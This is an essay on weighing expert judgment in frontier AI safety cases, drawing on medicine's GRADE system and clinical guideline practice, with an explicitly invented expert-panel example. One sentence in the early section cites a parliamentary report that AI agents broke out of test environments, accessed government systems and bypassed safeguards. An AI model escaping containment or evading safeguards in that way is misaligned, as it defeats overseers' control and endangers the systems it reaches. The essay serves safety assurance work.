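# Weighing expert judgment in frontier AI safety cases when empirical evidence is missing

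## Safety cases, missing evidence and the grading of evidence in medicine

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. A safety case is meant to let a reviewer trace the reasoning from the main conclusion down to individual test results and find where it might fail.

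Some claims in an AI safety case have no test results behind them. Nobody has run the decisive experiment, perhaps because nobody could, and the developer has asked experts for their judgment instead. Medicine has faced the same problem for much longer. Doctors have to treat patients whether or not a good trial exists, so the committees that write clinical guidelines have had to decide how far to trust a trial, a less rigorous study or an expert's opinion. Many of them now use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

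### Claims, arguments and evidence

One common way to lay out a safety case separates claims, arguments and evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, such as that a model cannot do a certain harmful thing. Evidence is whatever establishes facts that people can trust, such as data, test results or simulations. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

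The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to overlook. Suppose a model fails every question in a test of hacking skill, and its developer claims it cannot help an attacker. This result supports the claim only if the questions cover the skills attackers need and the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Both conditions are part of the argument, and either could be false even if the test result is accurate.

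The claims in a full safety case form a tree. The main claim, at the top, is that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Below it are narrower claims that together would make it true, and at the bottom are leaf claims, which rest directly on evidence rather than on further claims. Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, includes the leaf claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template places the evidence directly beneath this claim, without the connecting argument that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, would expect as safety engineers. Expert judgment can enter a safety case at any level, and it may be the only support for a leaf claim.

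The cyber template sets out an inability argument, which is that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), expected early AI safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which were already relatively well established, and expected these arguments to stop being central as models improved. Once a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, its developer has to argue instead that the capability will not cause unacceptable harm. That shift is under way. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Developers still use inability arguments for particular harms, but these arguments are hardest to defend when a model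 is close to having the relevant capability, which is also when a developer is most likely to want an expert's opinion.

Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if they stand, undermine a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Against the hacking test, a reviewer might object that the testers prompted the model carelessly and so understated its skill, which challenges the evidence. Another might object that real attackers work for days with software tools while the test consisted of short written questions, which challenges the step from evidence to claim. Or a security firm might report having watched the model carry out an attack, which would contradict the claim itself. A general unease that AI is unpredictable is not a defeater, because it gives the developer nothing specific to check or answer.

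### From nuclear plants to AI developers

According to Feakins and colleagues, the safety case first appeared formally in the United Kingdom's nuclear industry in 1965. The automotive, healthcare and high-rise building sectors later adopted it. In these industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep it current until the system goes out of service.

AI researchers borrowed the idea in 2024, chiefly in papers by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues. That same year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started a research programme on safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer states which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Most of this work concerns the decision to deploy a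 finished model, a focus that Feakins and colleagues think is too narrow.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved the question to an earlier stage, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. 卜 describes the review procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A second member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, in effect an organised search for defeaters, and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond, and each of the senior leaders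 who then review the case can veto the run.

All of this is company policy. The Commons committee found that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and it listed the lack of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. So in the United Kingdom, at least, developers largely decide whether expert judgment is enough to support a claim.

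### An invented example

The running example here is an invented one, in which a developer is preparing to release a new model. The developer's safety case includes the leaf claim "this model gives novices no meaningful help with hazardous laboratory work". All the numbers that follow are also invented.

Two pieces of evidence support the claim. The first is a benchmark, a fixed set of written questions about laboratory practice with known answers. The model gets 48 per cent of them right, and working scientists average 65 per cent (both figures are invented). The second is a panel of ten experts. The developer asked each of them to estimate the model's uplift, meaning how many percentage points access to it would add to a novice's chance of completing the work. The developer had decided beforehand that an uplift of 5 points or more (an invented threshold) would count as meaningful help.

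The ten invented answers, in percentage points, were 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 25. Their median is 2, well below the threshold. Their mean is 4.8, only just below it, and the single answer of 25 accounts for more than half of the total. The safety case could truthfully state that "eight of ten experts judged the uplift to be below the threshold", but this would omit what a reviewer most needs to know, which is why two experts disagreed and whether either had seen something the other eight had not.

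### Why the evidence is missing

A safety case for a conventional machine can rely on what its designers know. According to Lee and colleagues, engineers build such a system to a precise specification, analyze its possible failures with established techniques, and can count on the same inputs producing the same outputs. Once they have validated it against fixed requirements, the safety argument stays largely settled until the design changes. AI developers are in a weaker position, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

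Lee and colleagues note that discussions of AI safety tend to take place before any harm has occurred, so people infer its severity instead of observing it. In the invented example, the model is not yet on sale, so nobody can count the novices who have completed hazardous work with its help, and the absence of recorded cases is no reassurance.

Some direct tests are too dangerous to run. A developer could test the invented claim by giving novices the model and a laboratory and seeing how far they get, but if the claim is false, the experiment would create the danger it was meant to detect. The developer can substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills, but then someone has to judge how similar the skills are, so the argument still depends on expert judgment. Other tests take too long. A study that follows novices for a year can't help a company that has to decide next month.

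Medicine also uses treatments that have never been formally tested, but in many cases this is because their benefit was already obvious. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists resuscitation after cardiac arrest and adrenaline for anaphylactic shock among the treatments that nobody has thought worth studying formally. Patients had almost always done badly without them and did much better with them. When an AI developer forgoes a dangerous test, the answer is usually not obvious.

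Another difficulty is that the model is new, so much of the available evidence concerns an earlier version. Lee and colleagues stress that developers find out what a model can do after training it. A model's behaviour can also change with scale, with the wording of a prompt, or with fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. A supplier may update its model without telling the companies that build on it. Experts' knowledge is limited in the same way, because their sense of what these models can do comes from the ones they have used.

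Finally, a developer may be able to measure only a proxy, a stand-in for the quantity of interest. Many AI systems have no stable ground truth to test against, and Lee and colleagues note that evaluators of these systems instead compare them with an existing system or use substitutes such as simulated games, risk scores and expert consensus. In the invented example, both the benchmark and the expert panel are proxies. The benchmark tests written answers rather than laboratory work, and the panel's members were estimating an uplift that none of them had measured.

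Some of these gaps are likely to last longer than others. A model stops being new after some months of use, and a better benchmark may bring a proxy closer to what it is meant to measure, but a test that is too dangerous today will probably still be too dangerous next year. Relying on an expert's estimate for three months is different from relying on one indefinitely.

### GRADE in outline

GRADE grew out of an informal collaboration that began in 2000 among people dissatisfied with the many grading systems then used in health care. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries have endorsed or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. They include Cochrane, known for systematic reviews that gather and appraise all the studies on a question. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) is still the fullest single account, although a newer GRADE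 Book is gradually replacing it. A 2025 series of articles in the *BMJ* set out a simplified version, Core GRADE.

GRADE users first define the question by specifying the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes. They then rate the evidence separately for each important outcome, because the same studies can be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of trials in which everyone knows who is receiving which treatment. That knowledge can influence a doctor's decision about whether a patient has had a stroke, but it can hardly affect a count of deaths.

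Each outcome receives one of four certainty ratings, which express how confident users can be that the estimate is close to the true effect. High certainty means they can be very confident. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means confidence is limited, and very low certainty means the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

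GRADE's starting rating for evidence depends on the design of the studies. Randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people who received the treatment with people who did not, without assigning it themselves, start at low. The two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and researchers can never be sure that statistical adjustment has removed the effect of those differences. Expert opinion has no starting rating because GRADE does not treat it as a category of evidence.

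A study without a comparison group can still provide high-certainty evidence about a harm that hardly ever occurs without the treatment. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study found perforations in 0.85 per 1,000 people. It needed no comparison group because bowels seldom perforate by themselves within any given month.

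From the starting level, users can lower the rating for five reasons, by one or two levels each.

- **Risk of bias** covers faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received, or patients who dropped out and left no data.
- **Inconsistency** means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Disagreement may be hidden. Trials of the painkiller rofecoxib seemed to agree about heart attacks until investigators separated them by whether an outside committee had judged the outcomes. With such a committee the drug multiplied the risk by 3.88; without one the figure was 0.79, an apparent reduction.
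- **Indirectness** means that the evidence concerns different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question. One panel had excellent trials of antiviral drugs in seasonal influenza and needed advice on avian influenza. It judged the two viruses different enough to lower the rating by two levels, from high to low. Proxies belong here as well, for instance when a study measures bone density and the question is about fractures.
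- **Imprecision** means that the range of plausible values is too wide to settle the question.
- **Publication bias** arises when studies with unwelcome results stay out of sight. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as if they had been positive.

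Whether evidence is rated down for imprecision depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a review of trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 52. If the question is whether they prevent any deaths at all, the whole interval is above zero and the rating stands. If a benefit must reach 10 deaths prevented per 1,000 to be important, the interval crosses that threshold and the same data are rated down. If the threshold is 5, the rating stands again.

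The invented leaf claim, "no meaningful help", is likewise a claim that an effect lies below some threshold. Nobody can say how certain it is until the developer puts a number on "meaningful". Two of the ten invented answers fall above the invented threshold of 5 points, but only one would fall above a threshold of 12. However, a reviewer should not read this spread of opinions as a confidence interval.

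Users can also raise a rating, mostly for observational studies, and one reason to do so is a large effect. As a guide, they may raise it one level if a treatment more than doubles or more than halves a risk, and two levels if the risk changes fivefold in either direction, since hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain so large an effect. The odds of sudden infant death were about four and a half times as high among babies who slept on their fronts as among those who slept on their backs, which Guyatt, Wang and colleagues consider grounds for raising the rating one level.

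Another reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. A gradient can mislead, as when several studies found that pancreatic cancer became more common the more coffee people drank. The cause turned out to be smoking, because heavy smokers drank more coffee. The third reason in the *GRADE Handbook* applies when any plausible hidden difference between the groups would have shrunk the effect, so the true effect is probably larger. Core GRADE keeps only the first two reasons.

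These ratings depend on judgment. Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that two competent reviewers can look at the same borderline flaws and rate the evidence one level apart. For them, the system's merit is that it "requires explicit judgment that is made transparent to users". Safety case reviewers can realistically aim for the same transparency, so that a reader who disagrees with a rating can at least see which of the eight reasons to dispute.

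GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A panel's recommendation for or against a treatment can be strong or conditional, and high certainty need not make it strong. For example, good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy gives patients with one form of advanced lung cancer a few more months of life on average, but also causes more side effects and makes treatment more burdensome. Patients will reasonably differ over whether the extra months are worth this, so a panel may make only a conditional recommendation.

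Panels can also make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, but *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises them to do so only in special circumstances. A safety case can easily confuse how certain the evidence is with what to do about it. For the invented leaf claim, ten experts may help to establish how likely it is that the model adds less than 5 points (the invented threshold) to a novice's chances. Whether to release the model also depends on how bad the harm would be, what safeguards would cost and what the developer would lose by waiting, and an expert in laboratory work has no special authority on most of that.

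## How clinical guidelines rank and label expert opinion

GRADE has no rating for expert opinion, but most earlier systems for grading medical evidence did, and it was nearly always the lowest. Many guideline committees still use such a rating under various names. A developer who writes "expert consensus" beneath a leaf claim is using one of those names, which has had several different meanings in medicine.

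### From the lowest level to no level

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence by how well they protect against error. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination produced the first influential one in medicine in 1979, while working out which parts of the routine check-up helped patients. Level I was evidence from at least one properly randomised trial. Level II covered studies that compared groups without randomising them, comparisons between times or places, and results so dramatic that they needed no formal comparison, such as those of penicillin in the 1940s. Level III was the opinions of respected authorities, descriptive studies and the reports of expert committees.

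Guidelines rank trials above expert opinion because trials guard against errors that are common in personal experience. A doctor convinced that a treatment works may be remembering the patients who came back to thank her, and she can't know how they would have done without it. A trial has a comparison group and a plan for counting every patient. Researchers also publish a trial's methods, so readers can check them for mistakes, which they can't do with an expert's memory.

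David Sackett, one of the founders of evidence-based medicine, also worried about deference to experts. He complained that their opinions have "greater persuasive power than they deserve on scientific grounds alone". People hesitate to challenge an expert, he argued, so the expert's mistakes last longer. The passage appears in *Evidence from expert opinion*, part of the manual of JBI, an international organisation for evidence-based health care.

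Level III was an odd mixture, though, because a descriptive study contains data that a reader can examine, while an opinion may contain none. Even so, a 2023 infection-control guide for the Asia-Pacific region, the *APSIC guide for prevention of catheter associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs)*, still includes "opinions of respected authorities" in its lowest grade of evidence.

From the late 1990s, the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford published a more detailed ranking, with a separate column for each type of clinical question. The *Bologna Guidelines for Diagnosis and Management of Adhesive Small Bowel Obstruction (ASBO)*, from 2010, include a table in this form. The best evidence for a question about treatment is a systematic review of randomised trials with consistent results. For prognosis, it is a review of studies that follow patients from an early stage of the disease,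 because researchers can learn how an illness develops without randomising patients.

The Oxford ranking put expert opinion at the bottom, at level 5, if it was "without explicit critical appraisal". Level 5 also covered reasoning from physiology, laboratory research or first principles. An expert's opinion ranked above level 5 if the expert had openly appraised the relevant studies. When the Centre revised its table in 2011, it put "mechanism-based reasoning" at the lowest level and left expert opinion out.

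GRADE's designers had a more basic objection to giving expert opinion its own level of evidence. Schünemann and colleagues describe expert opinion as an interpretation of evidence in light of the expert's experience and knowledge. One expert may be interpreting a systematic review, while another may be thinking of a dozen patients in her own clinic. Putting both opinions on the same level doesn't show how reliable either one is. A panel that follows GRADE therefore identifies the evidence the expert is interpreting and rates that evidence. The dozen patients amount to a case series with no comparison group, which would usually rate as very low certainty.

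GRADE's approach can work in an expert's favour. The older hierarchies gave an opinion a little credit, however good its basis. GRADE gives no credit to an unexplained opinion, but an opinion that turns out to rest on good trials gets the credit those trials deserve.

### What panels do when good studies are missing

Few guideline committees can leave out every question that lacks a trial. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association keep a level for expert opinion in their joint guidelines. The *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains the current rules. The lowest level of evidence, C, has two parts. "Limited data" covers studies with weaknesses in design or execution, such as one hospital's report on 139 pregnant women who had a procedure for an abnormal heart rhythm. "Expert opinion" covers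 consensus based on clinical experience.

A recommendation at the expert opinion level does not have to cite a study, but the writing committee must support it unanimously or nearly unanimously and agree that it is essential. An ordinary recommendation needs just over 75 per cent of the votes. The higher threshold prevents a narrow majority from issuing a guideline based on a hunch. It protects less well against a shared mistake, since cardiologists who trained in similar hospitals and read the same journals may agree because of that common background, whether or not they are right.

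Otto and colleagues also say that committees should avoid recommendations based only on clinical experience where possible, and should almost never use level C evidence of either sort to declare a treatment useless or harmful. Committees may not support a recommendation solely by citing another guideline or an expert consensus document, but must go back to the original evidence. AI developers could usefully adopt this last rule. Without it, one company can cite another's expert panel and a third can cite both, which makes the original guess look like an established finding.

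*2024 Revision of the level of evidence grading system* (Jüni, Antoniou and colleagues, 2025) tightened the European Society of Cardiology's definitions of its evidence levels for treatment and prevention. It split level B in two but left level C undivided. Level C still covers observational studies without careful control of bias, single small trials, and expert consensus, so a reader can't tell from a C alone whether a recommendation is based on any data.

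The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, often declines to make a recommendation based on expert opinion when evidence is missing, poor or conflicting. It can instead issue an "I statement" declaring the evidence insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms. In 2023 it did this for skin examinations by a clinician to look for cancer in people without symptoms. An I statement is not advice against the service, and doctors still have to decide whether to offer it to their patients.

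When evidence is inadequate, a guideline panel has several options, including staying neutral, according to Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues (2012) in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*. The panel may recommend an intervention if the condition is very dangerous or the intervention carries little risk. If the possible harms are the main worry, it may advise against the intervention until better evidence arrives. Woolf and colleagues want panels to explain which course they took and why, and to disclose any step in their reasoning that rests on opinion, theory or clinical experience.

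An AI developer can't stay neutral about the main claim of a safety case, because it has to decide whether to release the model. But it can mark a leaf claim as having insufficient evidence and then check whether the rest of the case holds up without it.

### Advice too obvious to grade

GRADE panels can also issue a good practice statement, which is a recommendation that carries no certainty rating. The official guidance, *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2016), includes an example about congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder. Doctors should monitor patients for signs of excess glucocorticoid, a steroid hormone. No study has compared monitoring with not monitoring, but the signs appear fairly often, patients suffer if doctors miss them, and doctors can correct the problem. A panel could gather and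 link the evidence for each of these points, but it would learn nothing new.

As a quick test, Guyatt and colleagues suggest stating the alternative and asking whether it is absurd or plainly unethical. They then set five conditions and want panels to document their answer to each.

1. The statement is clear and specific enough to act on.
2. It is necessary, because some clinicians would otherwise fail to do the right thing.
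3. Acting on it would have large net benefits, after the panel has considered all relevant outcomes and later consequences.
4. Collecting and summarising the evidence would be a poor use of the panel's limited time.
5. The panel has written an explicit rationale that connects the indirect evidence to the advice.

The conditions rule out some advice that sounds obvious. One panel strongly recommended drugs for women with severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, though it rated the evidence very low. Guyatt and colleagues don't accept this recommendation as a good practice statement. The underlying evidence is easy to find, but it comes from people who were not pregnant and who took the drugs for long periods. Whether it applies to shorter treatment in pregnancy is debatable, so the recommendation needs a grade. Developers make a similar inference when they apply test results from an older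 model to a new one, and it may seem just as obvious to them.

Panels also make the opposite mistake of grading advice that needs no grade. Of 121 strong recommendations that the Endocrine Society made on low or very low certainty evidence, 43 were in fact good practice statements, as were 29 of 160 such recommendations from the World Health Organization. The panels rated the evidence low because they found no direct studies, although Guyatt and colleagues consider the indirect evidence in such cases to be high quality.

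Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, argues for abolishing the category. She objects that a panel that has not reviewed the evidence is poorly placed to know that the net benefit is large, and that a panel should never choose what kind of statement to make because it is short of time. She also describes how panels misuse these statements, issuing one after they have searched for studies and found too little to justify the strong recommendation they wanted. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, when there was no direct evidence about the new virus, guideline developers kept issuing ordinary recommendations that drew on research into related viruses, and she thinks they were right to do so.

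Her alternative is to name each statement after its proper basis. That basis may be systematic reviews, scientific fundamentals (such as choosing a mask by the size of the pathogen and the properties of the filter), practical experience of carrying out a procedure, human rights or ethics, or professional norms. Dewidar, Akl and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE Guidance*, moved partway in this direction. They kept good practice statements and the five questions, but now sort the statements by whether they rest on ethics and human rights, on essential principles and practices, or on established scientific evidence.

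A few claims in a safety case will be this obvious, such as the claim that the developer should run its tests on the model it is going to release. "This model gives novices no meaningful help with hazardous laboratory work" is not one of them, because the alternative is far from absurd.

### How much of practice rests on opinion

*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent count in cardiology. It covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with nearly 11,000 recommendations. Only 14 per cent of the recommendations had level A evidence, which generally means several randomised trials or one large one. Level C accounted for 46 per cent, and the proportions hardly changed over the 12 years.

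Gomes and colleagues describe all of level C as "expert opinion", which overstates the role of opinion because the level also includes weak studies. A smaller analysis by Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, gives some idea of how much. They counted 1,434 recommendations in 12 American cardiology guidelines. About 35 per cent were at level C, almost exactly the share that Gomes and colleagues found for the American guidelines. But only 200 of the 1,434, or 14 per cent, were expert opinion in the strict sense, and the rest of level C was based on limited data.

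Nobody can make the same correction for the European guidelines, because they do not subdivide level C, which covers 51 per cent of their recommendations. In some fields, nearly all recommendations are level C. *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines*, an analysis of the European advice on heart disease in pregnancy, reports 186 of 208 recommendations at level C and only one at level A.

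Gomes and colleagues found that 27 of the 29 American guidelines reported a systematic search for evidence, but 45 of the 47 European ones did not. A European level C may therefore mean either that good studies do not exist or that the committee did not find them. Safety case reviewers face the same ambiguity whenever a developer writes that no evidence is available.

Infectious disease guidelines show a similar pattern. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* (Nagavci, Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 66 guidelines from 2018 to 2023. Panels allowed expert opinion in 32 of them, and 448 of the 1,465 recommendations in those 32, about 30 per cent, rested on opinion or on a level of evidence that included it. That figure is an upper limit because 16 of the 32 guidelines put opinion and weak studies in the same level, and only one of the 16 specified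 which of the two each recommendation rested on. Nine others used expert opinion although they nominally followed GRADE, which has no level for it.

Nagavci and colleagues also found inconsistent wording, with eight different terms for expert opinion, including "expert judgment", "consensus recommendation" and "in our practice statement", and 42 different main verbs in the recommendations.

Guidelines from panels that allowed opinion were also less likely to report checking studies for risk of bias (19 per cent, against 78 per cent of guidelines that did not report using opinion). The choice of grading system may account for much of this gap, because every guideline in the second group followed GRADE, which requires users to consider risk of bias. The gap is therefore not good evidence that allowing opinion makes panels careless.

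The shortage of good evidence is just as plain when reviewers rate certainty instead of counting opinions. *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis* used GRADE to regrade 128 recommendations from 11 guidelines. It rated the certainty of the evidence very low for 60 per cent of them and high for none.

### What lay behind the label

None of these counts shows what panels meant by "expert opinion". To find out, Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues (2017) reviewed a decade of guidelines in *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*. They included 69 guidelines that used the term, with 2,390 recommendations, of which 907 (38 per cent) were labelled expert opinion. That percentage does not represent guidelines in general, because they excluded guidelines that never used the term.

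Panels gave no rationale for the label in 91 per cent of the 907 recommendations, though the recommendations often drew on research. Panels most often cited evidence extrapolated from studies of other questions: randomised trials in 40 per cent of cases, observational studies in 38 per cent, and case reports or case series in 2 per cent. In 2.5 per cent of the recommendations, the panel had extrapolated from a different patient population. Ponce and colleagues judged that another 5.6 per cent might have been good practice statements.

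None of the 907 was explicitly described as resting solely on the panel's clinical experience, although that is roughly how the American cardiologists now define expert opinion. Some may have rested on clinical experience alone, but too few rationales are on record to say how many.

In GRADE's terms, most of this evidence was indirect. A panel that extrapolated from a randomised trial could have lowered the rating for indirectness and finished at moderate or low certainty. Because it wrote "expert opinion" instead, readers did not know about the trial and could not give credit for it or question the extrapolation. Ponce and colleagues suggest that panels drop the label and describe the type of evidence.

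The same thing could easily happen in a safety case. In the invented panel of ten, an expert who answered "2 percentage points" may have extrapolated from a controlled study of how much web search helps beginners, or may have picked a small number that sounded reasonable. If the developer labels both kinds of answer "expert judgment", it understates the support for the extrapolation and overstates the support for the guess.

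### Whether consensus is an alternative to evidence

Besides labelling single recommendations, some medical societies classify whole guidelines, or the methods behind them, as "evidence-based" or "consensus-based". In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) call this distinction misguided and misleading.

They argue that evidence-based medicine means using the best evidence available, which may be a case report or the experience of individual clinicians. Even when the evidence is poor, a panel should search for it systematically and assess its quality. They also argue that good evidence still needs interpretation. A panel may have to decide whether results from a trial of mostly younger patients apply to a woman of 85, or whether a confidence interval is too wide. It settles such questions by consensus. It also needs consensus on values, as in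 the earlier example of chemotherapy for lung cancer.

What does separate good guidelines from bad ones, for Djulbegovic and Guyatt, is whether the panel's judgments have to be consistent with the underlying evidence. They suspect that the word "consensus" releases panels from this obligation. Yao and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, later found some support for the suspicion. Where American cardiology panels had only low-quality evidence, they made strong recommendations 58 per cent of the time if they relied on expert opinion and 38 per cent of the time if they relied on limited data. (GRADE users call such recommendations discordant.)

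The comparison may be unfair to the panels. Yao and colleagues cite, as one example of an unjustified strong recommendation, the advice that doctors should work out a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. The alternative would be to operate without doing so, so this looks very much like a good practice statement. If many of the opinion-only recommendations were like this, panels had good reason to make them strong.

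Readers reasonably want to know whether trials have settled a question or doctors have filled a gap. A certainty rating meets this need better than the old labels because it comes with reasons that readers can dispute, though a defender of those labels could reply that "consensus-based" at least warns readers of the gap.

JBI takes a more favourable view of expert opinion. It accepts in its manual that rigorous research is superior, but holds that where research is lacking, expert opinion may be the best evidence available and it is wrong to dismiss it as "non-evidence". Experts have knowledge that the journals don't contain. They have heard of unpublished studies with negative results, they know how colleagues actually practise, and they handle cases with a skill they may be unable to put into words.

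Most of this is compatible with GRADE. An unpublished study or a surgeon's record of her own patients is evidence if someone describes it. The main disagreement is over knowledge that the expert cannot describe. GRADE users cannot rate it, while JBI would count it as evidence if it has undergone critical and public scrutiny. It is hard to see how anyone could scrutinise an intuition directly. A panel could check whether an expert's intuitions have tended to be right, but that requires a record of past judgments and outcomes, which few panels in medicine or AI have kept.

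JBI is also wary of collective opinion. Group methods can reduce the bias of a single expert, but critics complain that consensus conferences often meet after the profession has settled on a view.

Philosophers of medicine have criticised evidence hierarchies. John Worrall argues that randomisation does not guarantee balanced groups in any particular trial, because chance may unevenly distribute some of the countless differences between patients. Nancy Cartwright argues that a trial shows only that a treatment worked for the people in it, so anyone who expects the treatment to work elsewhere also needs to know how it works and what it depends on. Jacob Stegenga concludes that medicine should give up all evidence hierarchies, including the most refined ones.

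Defenders of randomisation can answer Worrall fairly well. Chance imbalances tend to shrink as trials grow, and confidence intervals allow for them, but no sample size will correct the bias introduced when a doctor gives the new drug to her healthier patients. Cartwright's point is harder to answer, and GRADE largely incorporates it by making indirectness a reason to lower a rating. A GRADE user can answer Stegenga that study design sets only the starting level, though he could fairly reply that a ranking of starting levels is still a hierarchy.

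JBI reports that some critics also see expert opinion as different from trial evidence in kind rather than degree, which would mean that it does not belong at any level of a ranking. GRADE's designers reached the same conclusion for a different reason. They consider opinion an interpretation of the evidence rather than more evidence.

Even if trials deserve less trust than doctors have given them, none of these arguments makes an unexplained opinion more credible. Cartwright's argument does give experts an important role in judging whether a result from one setting will hold in another. AI developers constantly need this kind of judgment because they use test results to predict how a system will behave outside the test. But an expert who makes such a judgment has reasons for it, and a reviewer can ask for them.

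### What a label leaves out

A guideline's label for expert opinion can show how many experts agreed without showing how likely they are to be right. A recent German guideline on throat cancer, the *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, marks some recommendations as "expert consensus". According to the guideline, the experts chose which studies to cite for these recommendations, without a systematic search. The recommendations have no grade for the quality of the evidence. The guideline does grade agreement, with "strong consensus" meaning more than 95 per cent of the eligible votes and "consensus" meaning more than 75 and up to 95 per cent.

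In the invented example, eight of the ten experts put the uplift below the threshold of 5 percentage points, which would count as a consensus on the German scale. If the developer wrote only "expert consensus" in the safety case, a reader would not know what the eight estimates were based on or how much certainty they deserve. Suppose the developer instead wrote that five of the eight had extrapolated from studies of an earlier model, that three had given no basis, and that it rated the certainty of the claim as low (these details are also invented). A reviewer would then know to ask how the two models differ and what the other three experts based their estimates on.

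## Finding the judgments in a safety case and what lies behind them

The labels in a safety case don't reliably show how much it depends on experts. A developer may write "expert judgment" beneath one leaf claim and leave equally important judgments unmarked, such as the choice of a pass mark or the wording of a claim. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, but the one called "expert-driven" could include both a scientist's laboratory notes and her hunches. So a reviewer has to start by auditing every leaf claim, and every step from evidence to a claim or from one claim to another, and marking whatever came from somebody's judgment.

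### Four kinds of judgment

The reviewer then sorts the marked items into four kinds. A reported observation is something an expert saw or did, such as how many tasks she completed with the model's help. An estimate is a figure for a quantity that nobody has measured, such as the model's uplift for novices. An inference is a step in reasoning, such as treating a written test as a stand-in for laboratory work. A value judgment is about what matters and how much, such as how small an uplift must be to count as harmless.

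The sorting is useful because each kind needs a different check. A reviewer can compare an observation with the logs or have someone repeat the work. Estimates can sometimes be compared with what later happens. An inference needs an argument or, better, a study that compares the proxy with what it stands for. A value judgment needs someone who has the authority to make it and takes responsibility for it.

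In the invented example, an audit might produce the following entries.

| What the safety case relies on | Kind | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Some experts tried the model and got little out of it | Reported observation | Which version did they use, for how long, and on what tasks? |
| The median uplift is 2 percentage points | Estimate | What did each expert base the figure on? |
| A model that scores 48 per cent on written questions would be little help in a laboratory | Inference | Has anyone compared scores on these questions with practical results? |
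| An uplift below 5 points is not "meaningful" | Value judgment | Who chose 5, and why? |

The developer labelled only the panel's estimates as expert judgment. The benchmark is relevant to the claim only through an inference that nobody wrote down, though it looked like a plain test result. The 5-point threshold was also a judgment presented as a definition.

Experts often combine several kinds of claim in one sentence. "We found the model useless to a novice" might mean that three biologists each used the model for a day and finished nothing (an observation), that a novice would do no better (an inference), that the uplift is close to zero (an estimate), and that this uplift is acceptably low (a value judgment). The reviewer should split such sentences until each part makes only one kind of claim. This is tedious, but it usually reveals a judgment that nobody at the company remembers making.

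### Expert evidence and expert opinion

Medical guideline panels have struggled most to separate observations from everything else. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, illustrate the difference with prostate cancer. A patient who says that a screening test detected his cancer and that he is alive ten years later is giving evidence. If he says that screening saved his life, he is giving an opinion. A surgeon's report that none of the 100 patients she operated on died of prostate cancer is also evidence, but her claim that "prostatectomy is effective" is an opinion.

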